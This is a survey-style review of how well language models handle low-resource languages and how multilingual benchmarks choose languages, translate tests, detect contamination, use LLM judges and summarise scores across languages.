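Newer generative models also benefit from target-language data, but unevenly. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, studied decision models, which are language models fine-tuned to choose among given options, for example to decide whether a message is harmful. They trained each model on 24,000 items and replaced 0, 2,000 or 8,000 of the English ones with items in one other language. The table shows how many points accuracy in that language was below accuracy in English on matching test items:

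| Language | Qwen3.8: 0 / 2,000 / 8,000 items | Gemma 4: 0 / 2,000 / 8,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 19.6 / 13.9 / 11.9 | 4.6 / 4.8 / 5.4 |
| Swahili | 11.9 / 9.2 / 8.7 | 6.5 / 6.7 / 6.0 |
| Thai | 8.2 / 5.8 / 5.9 | 4.5 / 4.0 / 3.7 |
| Vietnamese | 3.4 / 3.1 / 2.4 | 3.0 / 4.0 / 2.8 |
| Indonesian | 3.2 / 2.1 / 2.5 | 2.4 / 1.9 / 2.2 |
| Malay | 2.6 / 0.3 / 1.5 | 1.7 / 1.2 / 1.8 |

With Qwen3.8, 8,000 items closed 39 percent of the gap in Tamil, 27 percent in Swahili and 28 percent in Thai. These shares are fairly similar, so Tamil gained the most points largely because its gap was the largest. In the other three languages, the gaps were too small to distinguish most gains from noise, which Du and colleagues put at 1.5 points.

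Gemma 4 had room to improve in Swahili, where its gap with English was larger than Qwen3.8's gaps in Vietnamese, Indonesian and Malay, but the gap stayed about the same at every amount of data. Du and colleagues attribute the differences between the models to pretraining, because before any fine-tuning Qwen3.8 scored 21.4 points lower in Tamil than in English, while Gemma 4 scored 3.9 points lower. None of their data mixes brought Qwen3.8's Tamil gap below about 12 points. A training penalty for inconsistency across languages, an idea close to alignment, made no difference beyond noise. Changing the base model made more difference to the Tamil gap than anything they did in fine-tuning.

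Most of these runs used a single seed, and each test had at most 100 items per language, so small differences mean little. The result for large gaps fits with *Quality or Quantity? (2024)*, a study of translation for 11 indigenous languages of the Americas. As the amount of translation data grew, scores soon levelled off for Aymara, Guarani and Quechua, the three languages with the most data, but kept rising for the other eight.

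### More text and new word pieces

Labelled data is expensive, and plain text in the language can be easier to find. The extension method of Wang and colleagues needs only plain text and took less than seven hours on one of Google's specialised processors. With labels only in English, it raised average F1 on names from 12.7 to 35.6 in the 11 languages that mBERT had not seen, and from 50.7 to 56.6 in 16 languages that mBERT already covered. The lower-scoring group gained more, which is the headroom pattern again.

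Results for individual languages vary widely around the averages. Akan gained 27 points and Amharic 40, while Tigrinya and Oromo gained only 3 each because they had so little text. Among the languages mBERT already covered, Thai gained 18.5 points and Yoruba 13.6, but Hungarian and Tagalog each lost about 4. The method also produces a separate model for each language, and extending mBERT for one language makes it worse for others, as happened when Hindi was added. Glot500-m avoids this by adding word pieces and text for hundreds of languages at once.

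These gains are larger than any that Nguyen and colleagues report for alignment, but the two studies used different tests and models. Nobody has compared the two methods on the same low-resource languages with the same amount of text. Researchers can use only the extension method for a language that has plain text but no translations.

### A closer source language

If distance from English is the problem, researchers can train on a language closer to the target. Ng, Rifandi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Distances are Practical for Equitable Cross-Lingual Transfer*, tested ways of choosing one for ten tasks, including WikiAnn and TyDiQA. They measured how much a choice loses compared with the best available source language:

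loss = 100 × (best score − score with the chosen source) / best score

If the best source language gives an F1 of 50 and English gives 40, choosing English loses 20 percent. On WikiAnn with XLM-R, always choosing English lost 21.8 percent on average. Choosing the source closest to the target language, based on the average of six distances that include grammar, ancestry, geography and script, lost 13.4 percent.

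Always choosing English hurt low-resource languages (classes 0 to 2) most. With XLM-R, their average loss was 20 percentage points higher than that of class 5 languages. Choosing by combined distance reduced this difference to about 16 points. A decision-tree model trained on other languages' transfer scores removed the difference, but this model needs such scores for the task in question.

Part of the difference between low- and high-resource languages comes from the formula, which divides the shortfall by the best score. A 5-point shortfall is a loss of 6 percent when the best score is 80 and 17 percent when it is 30. Ng and colleagues found that choosing a source language by a single distance lost roughly as many points in high-resource languages as in low-resource ones, which had lower scores to begin with. The best source for each language is the one with the highest test score, so when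 a test set is as small as some of WikiAnn's, that source's lead may be partly luck.

English is sometimes a good choice. For sorting sentences by topic with XLM-R, it lost 13.0 percent, compared with 27.9 percent for the averaged distance. This fits Blaschke and colleagues' finding that the most useful kind of similarity depends on the task. Similar grammar mattered most for tagging and parsing, and shared letter sequences for a topic classifier that counted them.

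Researchers can also choose a source language by comparing a model's own vectors. Lin (2025) reports in *Massively Multilingual Language Modeling and Adaptation* that one such similarity measure picked better source languages than traditional linguistic measures did. Ng and colleagues tested another, which compares mBERT's vectors for 100 Bible verses in each language. It was competitive overall but had a higher typical loss in low-resource languages than distance-based methods, probably because mBERT's vectors are least reliable for those languages.

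A closer source language also needs its own labelled data. Ng and colleagues could choose among 55 source languages for WikiAnn but only nine for TyDiQA.

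## Which languages are today's large language models tested on?

WikiAnn, TyDiQA and XNLI date from the era of encoder models. Developers of chat assistants prefer exam questions, mathematics problems and tests of instruction following, which also cover few languages well. Uppadhyay and colleagues published the most detailed count in October 2026, an audit of 51 benchmarks. They split the benchmarks into 242 datasets, since many reuse the same data. They used the language model Claude Opus 4.6 to extract each dataset's languages and origin from the papers, then checked the results by hand.

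Of the audit's 219 languages, 65 percent are low-resource ones in resource classes 0 and 1. These languages appear in few datasets and typically have tests for only one to three kinds of task, against 14 for the ten best-supplied languages. If each language in each dataset counts as one pair, those ten have 360 pairs, or 36 datasets each, while all the class 0 languages together have 178. More than half of those pairs test translation or classifying texts, for example by sentiment. Coding, safety and instruction following make up about 1 percent each.

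It is unclear how many languages depend on a single dataset. Uppadhyay and colleagues put the share at 36 percent, which would be 79 languages. But they also report a count of 48 out of 219 and print "37%" beside it, though 48 out of 219 is 22 percent. A surprising score in a language with only one dataset can't be checked against a second.

Of all the pairs of dataset and language, 56 percent are translations from English, 36 percent consist of text originally written in the language, and the rest are partly adapted. Only 35 percent of the datasets are translations, but a translated dataset usually covers many more languages than one written from scratch. The share of original text is about 40 percent for class 5 languages and about 20 percent for class 0. African languages are a partial exception, since Sub-Saharan Africa has the highest share of original material of any region, thanks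 to projects such as MasakhaNER.

### What developers report

Uppadhyay and colleagues also examined the reports, model cards and blog posts for 23 models released between 2024 and 2026, of which 15 were open-weight (anyone can download them) and eight were closed. Eight of the 23 releases (35 percent) included no multilingual test. Eleven of the 15 open-weight releases listed the languages tested, but only one of the eight closed ones did. The three most popular multilingual tests each appeared in only four releases, so readers can rarely compare two developers on the same test. Developers almost never used tests written in the target languages.

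One recent exception is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a document that accompanied the model's release in September. Anthropic used two multilingual tests. One was MILU, which tests culturally specific knowledge in ten Indian languages and English. The other was Global MMLU, which extends an English exam on school and university subjects to 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. The table shows average accuracy over the languages in each test:

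| Model | Global MMLU (42 languages) | MILU (11 languages) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 92.5 | 92.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 93.6 | 92.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.0 | 93.0 |

Anthropic acknowledges that the quality of Claude's output varies by language, but these averages can't show by how much. For example, the overall average would be 94.0 if Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa averaged 74.5 and the other 39 languages scored 95.5. The 0.4-point gain over Fable 5 could be an improvement of 0.4 points in every language, or of about 17 points in one language and none in the rest. The gain also comes from a single run.

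OpenAI has been more specific about low-resource languages in the past. Its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reported a significant improvement on text in languages other than English. OpenAI worked with outside researchers on tests in Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba, and found that the gap with English had narrowed. Five languages is a small number, but others can check the claim because OpenAI named them.

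The languages a company uses to address its users are weaker evidence of which languages it tests its models on. OpenAI published Swahili and Malayalam versions of *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for its September 2026 model. Both open with scores on mathematics problems, ARC-AGI-3 and a hacking test, none of which measures ability in Swahili or Malayalam.

Claims of language support are usually much broader than the tests. Google says Gemma 3 supports over 140 languages, but Global MMLU covers only 42, so it leaves roughly 100 or more of them untested. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on text in 119 languages, according to *IndicParam*, a study of Indian languages by Maheshwari, Sharma and colleagues (2025). By contrast, Moonshot, another Chinese developer, calls its Kimi K2.5 "very English centric". Uppadhyay and colleagues list Kimi K2.5, along with the GPT and Grok models, among those with little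 published evidence of multilingual ability.

### How translated tests can mislead

Translating a benchmark gives every language the same questions, so scores are easier to compare across languages than in TyDiQA, where each language has its own questions. Translation is also cheap enough to cover many languages.

A model's score on a translated test depends on the translation as well as the model. Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to Global MMLU and similar tests in *Language Equality has a Price*, and add that the questions still centre on the English-speaking world. A question on American history in Yoruba tests whether a model can apply what it learned in English, but shows little about whether it could help a Yoruba speaker with Nigerian law or a local school syllabus.

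Government AI safety institutes ran into both problems when they tested how two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, respond to harmful requests in ten languages. For the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), they translated more than 6,000 prompts from English, partly by machine, and native speakers checked the translations. English names left in the prompts sometimes produced a mixture of languages, which made the tests less effective. Some prompts referred to Japanese media figures, who may be unfamiliar to speakers of Telugu or Swahili. The institutes concluded that prompts should be adapted to each culture, not just translated literally.

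In the same exercise, the models' safeguards in other languages performed within roughly 10 to 15 percent of their English results. Some of that gap may come from the translated prompts, although poor translation doesn't always lower scores, as XLM-R's results in Quechua showed.

### Test questions that a model has already seen

Contamination occurs when test items end up in a model's training data, so that the model can recall an answer instead of working it out. Translated tests can also be contaminated through the original language. If a model's pretraining data included an English mathematics problem and its solution from the web, the model may only need to recognise the problem when a benchmark poses it in Swahili. Searching the training data for the Swahili wording would not reveal this.

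Uppadhyay and colleagues tested seven open-weight models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, for contamination in two ways. First, they had a large language model write nine paraphrases of each test item. A model that does better on the original wording than on the paraphrases, by more than chance would explain, has probably seen the original. Second, they asked the models to pick the original item from five options, which also included slightly altered copies and "none of these". Guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time.

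| Test | Released | Model–language pairs flagged by paraphrases | Quiz, English items | Quiz, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X (paraphrases) | 2019 | 67.9% | 47.6% | 30.1% |
| MGSM (mathematics) | 2022 | 45.5% | 44.0% | 29.6% |
| AfriMGSM (mathematics) | 2024 | 21.0% | 45.7% | 15.3% |
| MILU (knowledge) | 2024 | 0.0% | 37.9% | 18.6% |
| Global MMLU (knowledge) | 2024 | 1.7% | 26.1% | 16.6% |

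The paraphrase method flags a pair when a result at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time. It should flag up to about 5 percent of clean pairs by accident, so the figures for MILU and Global MMLU are not evidence of contamination, but those for PAWS-X and MGSM are far too high to be explained by chance. Older and better-known tests seem to be the most contaminated, which is a reason to distrust high scores on them in any language.

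The quiz results suggest that contamination is mostly a problem in English, but the quiz works worse in other languages. Another language model, GPT-4.1, wrote the altered copies, and it often made only tiny changes in languages it handles less well. In the Amharic part of AfriMGSM, the copies differed from the original by only 5.8 percent, compared with 48.1 percent in the English part of Global MMLU. Even a model that had memorised the Amharic item would struggle to pick it out from nearly identical copies. Uppadhyay and colleagues therefore warn that contamination may only appear lower in low-resource languages because the quiz is worse at detecting it there.

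The quiz prompt also includes the dataset's name, which can affect the answer. When the team showed models the same 100 English problems under the names AfriMGSM and MGSM, the recognition rate changed by 1 to 23 points, depending on the model. The paraphrase method depends on faithful paraphrases, which are harder to produce in low-resource languages.

Methods for detecting contamination can also contradict each other. Earlier studies, which looked for overlapping text among other signs, judged all seven models they tested to be contaminated on FLORES, the source of the sentences in SIB-200. The paraphrase method flagged 1.2 percent of pairs on the same benchmark. Developers could settle some of these questions by searching their own training data, but only three of the 23 releases came with any contamination test, and all three used techniques designed for English.

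### Judges that nobody checked

Exact match and F1 are poor measures of the free text that chat assistants write, so researchers now often use another language model to grade it, which is called LLM-as-a-judge. The judge model takes the question and the answer, sometimes with a reference answer or marking rules, and returns a score or picks the better of two answers. Qualified human graders are hard to find for low-resource languages, which makes this method attractive, but the judge model may also perform poorly in the language.

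*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys 33 papers on this practice. In 23 of them, researchers compared the judge with human or other reference labels in at least one language, sometimes only English. One team built a judge of conversations in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but checked it against human ratings only in English.

In eight papers, researchers made no such check. Three of these used judges on low-resource languages (classes 0 to 3 in this survey). In one, GPT-4o graded Nepali text, and in another, three commercial models graded Yoruba answers. In the third, researchers used a judge in 18 languages, including Swahili and Telugu, and treated its preferences as correct. In 15 of the 33 papers, researchers used judges from only one model family, so a weakness shared by that family would go unnoticed.

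Where researchers checked, judges were less reliable in low-resource languages. One study measured the consistency of judges' verdicts in 25 languages and found an average Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Larger size did not directly make judges more consistent. Another study found that when human graders disagreed, GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than they did, most of all in lower-resource languages and those in non-Latin scripts. This kind of error inflates models' scores in the languages where they are weakest.

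From the start, the safety institutes had people who knew each language review the judge's verdicts, and the human verdict counted when the two differed. The institutes found the judge promising as a first pass but still wanted people to review its work, particularly where an answer combined a warning with harmful details.

### Kazakh and Mongolian

Studies of one or two languages can show what a broad average leaves out, though they also use averages. For *Left Behind*, Beibitkhan (2026) wrote 50 questions with human-made versions in English, Kazakh and Mongolian. Thirty were neutral questions of fact, reasoning and technical knowledge, and 20 concerned Kazakh or Mongolian culture. Eight models answered every question under five conditions, giving 2,000 responses. The models answered directly in each of the three languages, and for Kazakh and Mongolian they also translated the question into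 English, answered it, and translated the answer back.

Each answer received up to two points each for accuracy, fluency and completeness. As a share of the maximum, the models averaged 90.7 percent in English, 76.9 in Kazakh and 74.0 in Mongolian. The gaps of 13.8 and 16.7 points are large, but one model accounts for more than half of each:

| Models | English | Kazakh | Mongolian |
|---|---|---|---|
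| Five trained mainly on English, such as GPT-5.2 | 92.2 | 88.2 | 87.3 |
| Qwen3 and DeepSeek V3.2 | 91.2 | 79.2 | 75.3 |
| Aya Expanse | 82.3 | 15.7 | 4.7 |
| All eight | 90.7 | 76.9 | 74.0 |
| All except Aya Expanse | 91.9 | 85.6 | 83.9 |

Without Aya Expanse, the gaps shrink to about 6 and 8 points. Aya Expanse often answered Kazakh questions in Kyrgyz, a related language. Its developer, Cohere, lists 23 languages for the model, and neither Kazakh nor Mongolian is among them. Beibitkhan presents the Kyrgyz answers as the failure of a model built for more than 100 languages, but that description fits an earlier Aya model. So the result mostly shows how a model performs in languages it was never meant to cover.

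Going through English raised the scores of Qwen3 and DeepSeek by 2.2 points in Kazakh and 4.3 in Mongolian, and slightly lowered the scores of the five English-first models. With 50 questions, differences this small could be due to chance.

The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the reference answers, and Beibitkhan reports no comparison with human graders. That matters for the fluency scores. The average for Mongolian was 87.5 percent, and Aya Expanse's total was so low that its fluency score can't have exceeded about 14 percent, so the other seven models must have averaged at least 98 percent. They may write nearly flawless Mongolian, but a judge with a weak grasp of the language might give the same scores. Beibitkhan's warning that models sound fluent while getting facts wrong is plausible, but the claim about fluency depends on this unchecked judge. The accuracy scores are more reliable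 because the judge could compare answers with the references.

### Eleven languages of India and Nepal

Maheshwari and colleagues avoided both translation and judges by collecting 13,207 multiple-choice questions from the 2012 to 2018 papers of India's national examination for university teachers and doctoral students. The questions cover 11 languages with about 280 million speakers in total. Nepali, Marathi, Gujarati and Odia each have between 334 million and 1.6 billion words in FineWeb2, a large collection of web text. Sanskrit has 17 million, Maithili has 14 million, and Konkani, Santali, Bodo and Dogri have fewer than 3 million each. There is no figure for Rajasthani, which has about 26 million speakers.

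Gemini 2.5 Flash did best of the 20 models tested, answering 58 percent of questions correctly on average, followed by GPT-5 with 45 percent and DeepSeek-V3.2 with 43 percent. In Bodo and Santali, no model scored above 53 percent, and most scored below 36. Newer models would probably do better, but MILU, on which Anthropic reports 93 percent, also omits Bodo, Santali and Dogri. Its ten Indian languages all have far more speakers.

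Gemini averaged 59.2 percent in the least-resourced languages, slightly higher than its overall average. Sanskrit raises this figure because it counts twice, once alone (72.4 percent) and once mixed with English (80.3 percent). If the eight sets in the group count equally, the other six average about 53 percent, so the choice of languages again hides Gemini's weaker results.

These scores measure knowledge more than language ability. Only 0.6 percent of the Gujarati questions and 28 percent of the Rajasthani ones concern grammar or other aspects of language, and the rest test factual knowledge. Without an English version of the same questions or scores from human candidates, it is hard to tell whether a model failed to read Bodo or did not know the answer. The exam papers were also public for years, so models may have seen them in training, although the paraphrase method flagged only 4.3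 percent of model–language pairs on this test.

### Irish and Maltese

Hakimov and colleagues tested nine recent models in the 24 official languages of the European Union and six others. The models played 14 dialogue games, such as describing a word without using a list of forbidden ones. A program checked the rules and the result, so the test needed no judge and no reference answers. The score is the share of games a model finished without breaking the rules, multiplied by how well it did in them, on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows five of the models:

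| Language | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.8 | 84.4 | 65.6 | 50.6 | 55.6 |
| Latvian | 91.8 | 79.9 | 61.9 | 49.0 | 50.2 |
| Romanian | 74.1 | 73.0 | 61.9 | 43.0 | 45.7 |
| Maltese | 92.0 | 75.6 | 45.4 | 34.2 | 40.1 |
| Irish | 84.9 | 76.3 | 40.5 | 16.9 | 32.4 |
| Mean of 30 languages | 88.8 | 78.9 | 62.6 | 50.3 | 46.9 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, the two commercial models, do nearly as well in Irish and Maltese as in many languages with far more web text. The three open-weight models in the table score 23 to 34 points lower in Irish than in English, but this barely affects their averages. Leaving out Irish and Maltese would raise Gemma 4's mean only from 50.3 to about 52.

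The strongest models' scores don't consistently rise with the amount of text available in a language. GPT-5.4 does worst in Romanian, which has much more text than Maltese, so the localised games probably differ in difficulty. GPT-5.2 translated the game instructions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected them, which may have made the instructions easier for later models from the same two companies. Native speakers checked six languages, but not Irish or Maltese.

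Good results in Irish and Maltese may not carry over to a language like Bodo. Irish and Maltese are official languages of the European Union, whose institutions translate many documents into them. Most languages with as little web text have no comparable source of translations.

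## How can languages be chosen and results reported so that a gain means more?

Researchers often call a short list of test languages "typologically diverse", meaning that the languages differ in structure, such as word order. The phrase suggests that results will hold for languages in general. *What is "Typological Diversity" in NLP?* (Ploeger, Poelman and colleagues, 2024) found 110 papers that made this claim but no agreement about what it meant. Many gave no justification, and one made the claim about English, French and Spanish. The median list had 11 languages. German, Russian and Finnish each appeared in more than half of the papers, while no language of the Americas appeared in more than ten papers.

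### Choosing by grammar, family, script or speakers

Authors who justify their choice of languages usually cite the number of language families it covers, but families are an imperfect guide to structure. *A Principled Framework for Evaluating on Typologically Diverse Languages* (Ploeger, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Grambank, a database of the grammar of 2,467 languages and dialects. For 32 percent of them, the language with the most similar grammar belonged to another family. Families also range in size from Basque, which is a family by itself, to Niger-Congo, which has more than 1,000 languages.

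Their alternative is to measure grammar directly. They describe each language by about 200 yes-or-no features, such as whether it has articles, and compute a distance for every pair:

distance = √( (all features / features known for both languages) × number of features that differ )

The first factor makes up for gaps in the database. If linguists have described 150 of 200 features for both languages and 60 of those differ, the distance is √(200/150 × 60) = 8.9. The program then starts with the language furthest from all the others and adds one language at a time, by one of two rules. MaxSum adds the language with the largest total distance to those already chosen, and MaxMin adds the one whose nearest chosen neighbour is furthest away. Suppose two languages have been chosen, candidate A is at distances 9 and 2 from them, and candidate B is at distance 5 from both. MaxSum adds A, because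 its total distance is 11 and B's is 10, while MaxMin adds B, because its nearest chosen neighbour is at distance 5 and A's is at distance 2.

Ploeger and colleagues tested the rules on Taxi-1500, in which a model sorts Bible verses into six topics. They chose 20 languages in several ways and compared the average scores with the average over all 1,506 languages for which they had both test data and grammar data:

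| How the 20 languages were chosen | mBERT | XLM-R large | Glot500-m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most used in "typologically diverse" papers | 39.7 | 59.7 | 54.6 |
| MaxSum | 12.7 | 5.9 | 9.6 |
| MaxMin | 13.7 | 13.6 | 13.9 |
| At random from different families | 12.7 | 8.6 | 10.8 |
| All 1,506 languages | 13.7 | 10.1 | 14.4 |

The popular languages gave averages three to six times too high. They also got the ranking wrong, since XLM-R comes first of the three models on the popular list and last on the full one. MaxMin came closest overall, although it overstated XLM-R by 3.5 points and left the three models almost tied. Drawing languages at random from different families did nearly as well on average, with single draws varying by up to about two points. So most of the improvement comes from abandoning the popular list, and it matters much less whether the replacement uses grammar or families.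 (The paper calls these scores accuracy, but several are lower than guessing among six topics would give, so they are probably F1.)

Grambank covers only grammar, so a list of languages based on it could miss the tokeniser failures that left mBERT unable to find names in Amharic. Choosing languages by script would catch those failures, and a language's script is easy to look up. Benchmark designers rarely do this, and Uppadhyay and colleagues found the Ethiopic, Khmer and Burmese scripts in only one to three benchmarks each.

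Choosing languages by number of speakers suits claims about people rather than about languages. The technology available in a language is only loosely related to its number of speakers. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026) estimates that a language with ten times as many speakers has only about twice as many language models, and finds that the languages with more models than their size would predict are overwhelmingly European. *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig, 2021) found that the economic output of a language's speakers predicted the number of research papers on it better than the number of speakers did.

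The grammar rule would extend TyDiQA to a language with very few speakers, the opposite of what the speaker rule would do. MaxSum's first addition would be Movima, which is spoken in lowland Bolivia. Adding it raises the share of possible grammatical feature values on the list from 88 to 93 percent. It also raises entropy, which measures how evenly the languages split on each feature, from 0.63 to 0.69 on a scale up to 1. Ploeger and colleagues calculated this for the original 11 languages, seven of which had enough data in Grambank, so the first addition to the nine gold-passage languages might differ. TyDiQA's method couldn't be used for Movima, because it needs a Wikipedia in the language. Ploeger and colleagues don't recommend adding such languages in every case, and suggest first narrowing the candidates to those with willing annotators. When they did this for a collection of parsed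 sentences, they chose Seri, a language of Mexico with no known relatives, from 17 candidates.

The speaker rule would add Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, which rank highest when Blasi and colleagues order needs by population. Mandarin would add a new family and a writing system without spaces, the feature that led Clark and colleagues to drop Thai and Japanese. Hindi and Spanish would join three other Indo-European languages. The new average would represent far more people, but it would be less informative about low-resource languages because all three additions have plenty of text. When Blasi and colleagues balance population against equal treatment of languages, they arrive at others, including Amharic, Bambara, Thai and Yoruba. Of the rules here, this compromise is the most likely to help a benchmark used to make claims about low-resource languages with many speakers.

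### Reporting more than one average

Printing every language's score takes a page in an appendix and lets readers compute any other summary. Even a score for one language can average over groups that a system serves unequally. In Blasi and colleagues' figures for question answering, systems performed about 10 percent worse for speakers of Coastal Swahili in Tanzania than for speakers in Kenya.

The next step is to report means by resource tier, using the same tiers for every model. If the tiers follow each model's own pretraining data, as in the tests by Rajaee and colleagues, a language can be low-resource for one model and unseen for another, so the tier means are not comparable between models. Tiers based on resource classes or CommonCrawl size avoid this problem.

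Another option is to report how much scores vary across languages. *Differential Privacy, Linguistic Fairness, and Training Data Influence* (2023) defines linguistic fairness as zero variance in a model's loss across languages. This is a poor goal by itself, because a model that fails equally in every language meets it, but the spread is informative when reported with the mean. When XLM-R replaced mBERT on TyDiQA, the mean exact match over eight languages rose by 2.0 points, but the standard deviation across languages rose from 5.5 to 14.9, and the lowest score fell from 32.7 (Bengali) to 10.9 (Korean). Reporting either the standard deviation or the lowest score would have prompted someone to look into the Korean result.

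Blasi and colleagues weight languages by their speakers, with an exponent τ that sets how much population counts:

weight of a language = speakers^τ / sum of speakers^τ over all languages

Setting τ to 1 gives every speaker equal weight, while setting it to 0 gives every language equal weight. Suppose a model scores 80 in a language with 100 million speakers and 40 in one with a million. The weighted mean is 79.6 when τ is 1, 76.4 when τ is 0.5 and 60 when τ is 0. Blasi and colleagues apply the formula to all of the world's roughly 6,500 languages, and untested languages count as zero. Question answering had tests in at most 17 languages, so its score with τ = 0 could not exceed about 0.3 percent. The score therefore measures the whole field and is not much use for comparing two models on the same benchmark.

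### One result, recomputed

XTREME-R's WikiAnn results show how much the summary matters. Ploeger and colleagues sorted the benchmark's languages by how they inflect words, using a published atlas of language structures. Some languages mostly add suffixes, others prefixes, and some hardly change their words at all. Of the 48 languages, 31 are strongly suffixing. The table compares the large XLM-R with mBERT when languages count equally, when types count equally, and in the worst-served type:

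| Summary | mBERT | XLM-R large | XLM-R's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 48 languages equal | 62.68 | 64.43 | +1.75 |
| Six groups equal, including eight unclassified languages | 61.73 | 62.02 | +0.29 |
| Five known types equal | 61.85 | 61.69 | −0.16 |
| Languages with little affixation (4) | 49.38 | 48.17 | −1.21 |

XLM-R's lead comes from suffixing languages, and it disappears when the 31 strongly suffixing languages together get no more weight than any other type. The safer reading of all four rows is that XLM-R is better at finding names in languages like most of those in the benchmark. A reader who saw only the first row would conclude that it is better at finding names in general.

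The recomputed figures also have weaknesses. Two of the five types contain a single language each, so the weight of one of these languages, probably Swahili, rises from 2 percent of the average to 20 percent. The worst-served group almost certainly includes Thai, whose near-zero scores probably reflect the data more than the grammar. Regrouping can also widen a lead instead of shrinking it. On TyDiQA, XLM-R's F1 advantage over mBERT grows from 5.9 points to 8.1 when the three known types count equally.

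### Intervals that treat languages as a sample

In *From tests to effect sizes*, Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025) ran the 61-language simulation in which standard errors grew once the languages themselves varied. They also separated the sources of variation in XQuAD scores for four generative models by sampling five answers to each question and resampling the questions. F1 had an average standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.5 points within a language, from both the sampling of answers and the choice of questions, and a standard deviation of 5 to 12 points between languages. For Aya Expanse, the most variable of the four, the standard error of a mean over 12 languages is about 0.4 points if only variation within languages counts, and 3.5 if the languages are treated as a sample from a larger set.

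Even when the scores in each language are precise, the choice of languages can decide which model has the higher average. Clarus-7B beat Gemma 2 by 8.8 points in English and lost to it by 9.0 in German, with standard errors below 2 in both. The more of a benchmark's languages give results like English, the better Clarus-7B's average will be relative to Gemma 2's.

An interval over languages takes only a few lines of code. *The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a version for ten languages:

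1. Draw ten languages at random from the ten tested, allowing repeats, and use the same draw for the old and the new method.
2. Compute the improvement in the average for that draw.
3. Repeat 200,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results.

This procedure gives an interval of roughly −11 to +11 points around the mean of 2.0 when applied to the eight exact-match gains from mBERT to XLM-R on TyDiQA. Without Korean, the interval is about 3 to 12. Running several seeds, as Wu and Dredze recommend, would have dealt with the accidental Korean result, but it would not have narrowed the part of the interval due to real differences between languages. The interval also assumes that the tested languages are a fair sample, so it can't correct for a biased selection rule such as XTREME's.

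### Estimating scores where no test exists

Machine translation can produce a test in almost any language that a translation system covers. Filtering out bad items helped Rajaee and colleagues only sometimes, and it also requires a judge that supports the language. Their judge supports about 140 languages, but they translated the tests into 198.

Machine-translated tests seem better at ranking languages than at giving exact scores. Rajaee and colleagues ranked languages by each model's accuracy, once on human translations and once on machine translations. The correlations between the two rankings ranged from 0.77 to 0.99, with a mean of 0.87, although the paper's introduction gives 0.95. A machine-translated test can therefore help find the languages in which a model is weakest, at least among languages that translate reasonably well.

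Measuring how well a model itself translates takes fewer resources than testing it on the task. In *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation*, Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) had 14 models translate English sentences into up to 120 languages. They scored the translations with seven automatic measures and correlated those scores with results on nine benchmarks, language by language. Their main figures come from one model, Phi-4. The median correlations were 0.87, 0.89 and 0.91 for the three measures that use neural networks, and 0.63 for chrF++, which counts overlapping characters and words.

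The correlations are less consistent when the benchmarks are separated. The last column covers only low-resource languages (by resource class), where there were enough of them to calculate it:

| Benchmark | Languages | Median correlation | Low-resource languages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AfriMMLU (knowledge) | 17 | 0.92 | −0.08 |
| HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) | 30 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Belebele (reading) | 115 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
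| Global MMLU (knowledge) | 14 | 0.78 | – |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 31 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| MLQA (question answering) | 6 | 0.76 | – |
| AfriXNLI (inference) | 17 | 0.72 | −0.15 |
| MGSM (mathematics) | 10 | 0.72 | – |
| INCLUDE (regional knowledge) | 44 | 0.62 | 0.92 |

Belebele is the best evidence for the method, since it has 115 languages and the correlation holds among the low-resource ones. On the two African benchmarks, the correlation vanishes among low-resource languages. The 17 languages seem to be French and 16 African languages, and French probably produces much of the 0.92, since one would expect Phi-4 to do well at everything in French. If Phi-4 does little better than guess in the weakest languages, its scores there vary too little for translation quality to predict. HellaSwag and TruthfulQA raise a different doubt, because their versions in other languages are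 machine translations. If a language is hard to translate, both the test and Phi-4's translations would be worse, and that alone would make test scores correlate with translation quality.

How well the method works also depends on the model. The pattern almost disappeared for the smallest Gemma 3, with 1 billion parameters. Results were also erratic for the 27-billion version, where one of the neural measures had a correlation of −0.74 with mathematics scores. Issaka and colleagues recommend translation as a first screening, followed by real tests. That seems right for reading comprehension, but translation is unproven as a screening for knowledge or mathematics in African languages.

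Researchers can also predict a score without running any test. *Predicting Performance for Natural Language Processing Tasks* (2020) did this with regression on past results. Ahuja, Dandapat and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Static Models and Test Sets*, applied the idea to mBERT. Their predictors included the amount of pretraining text in a language, the quality of its tokenisation and its similarity to the training language. To check a prediction, they hid one language's score, fitted the model on the rest, and compared the prediction with the hidden score. The table gives the average error in points for three methods, and the first simply guesses the mean of the other languages:

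| Test | Mean of other languages | Machine-translated test | Linear prediction model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X | 7.2 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| XNLI | 5.3 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| XQuAD | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| TyDiQA | 7.8 | 7.8 | 4.7 |

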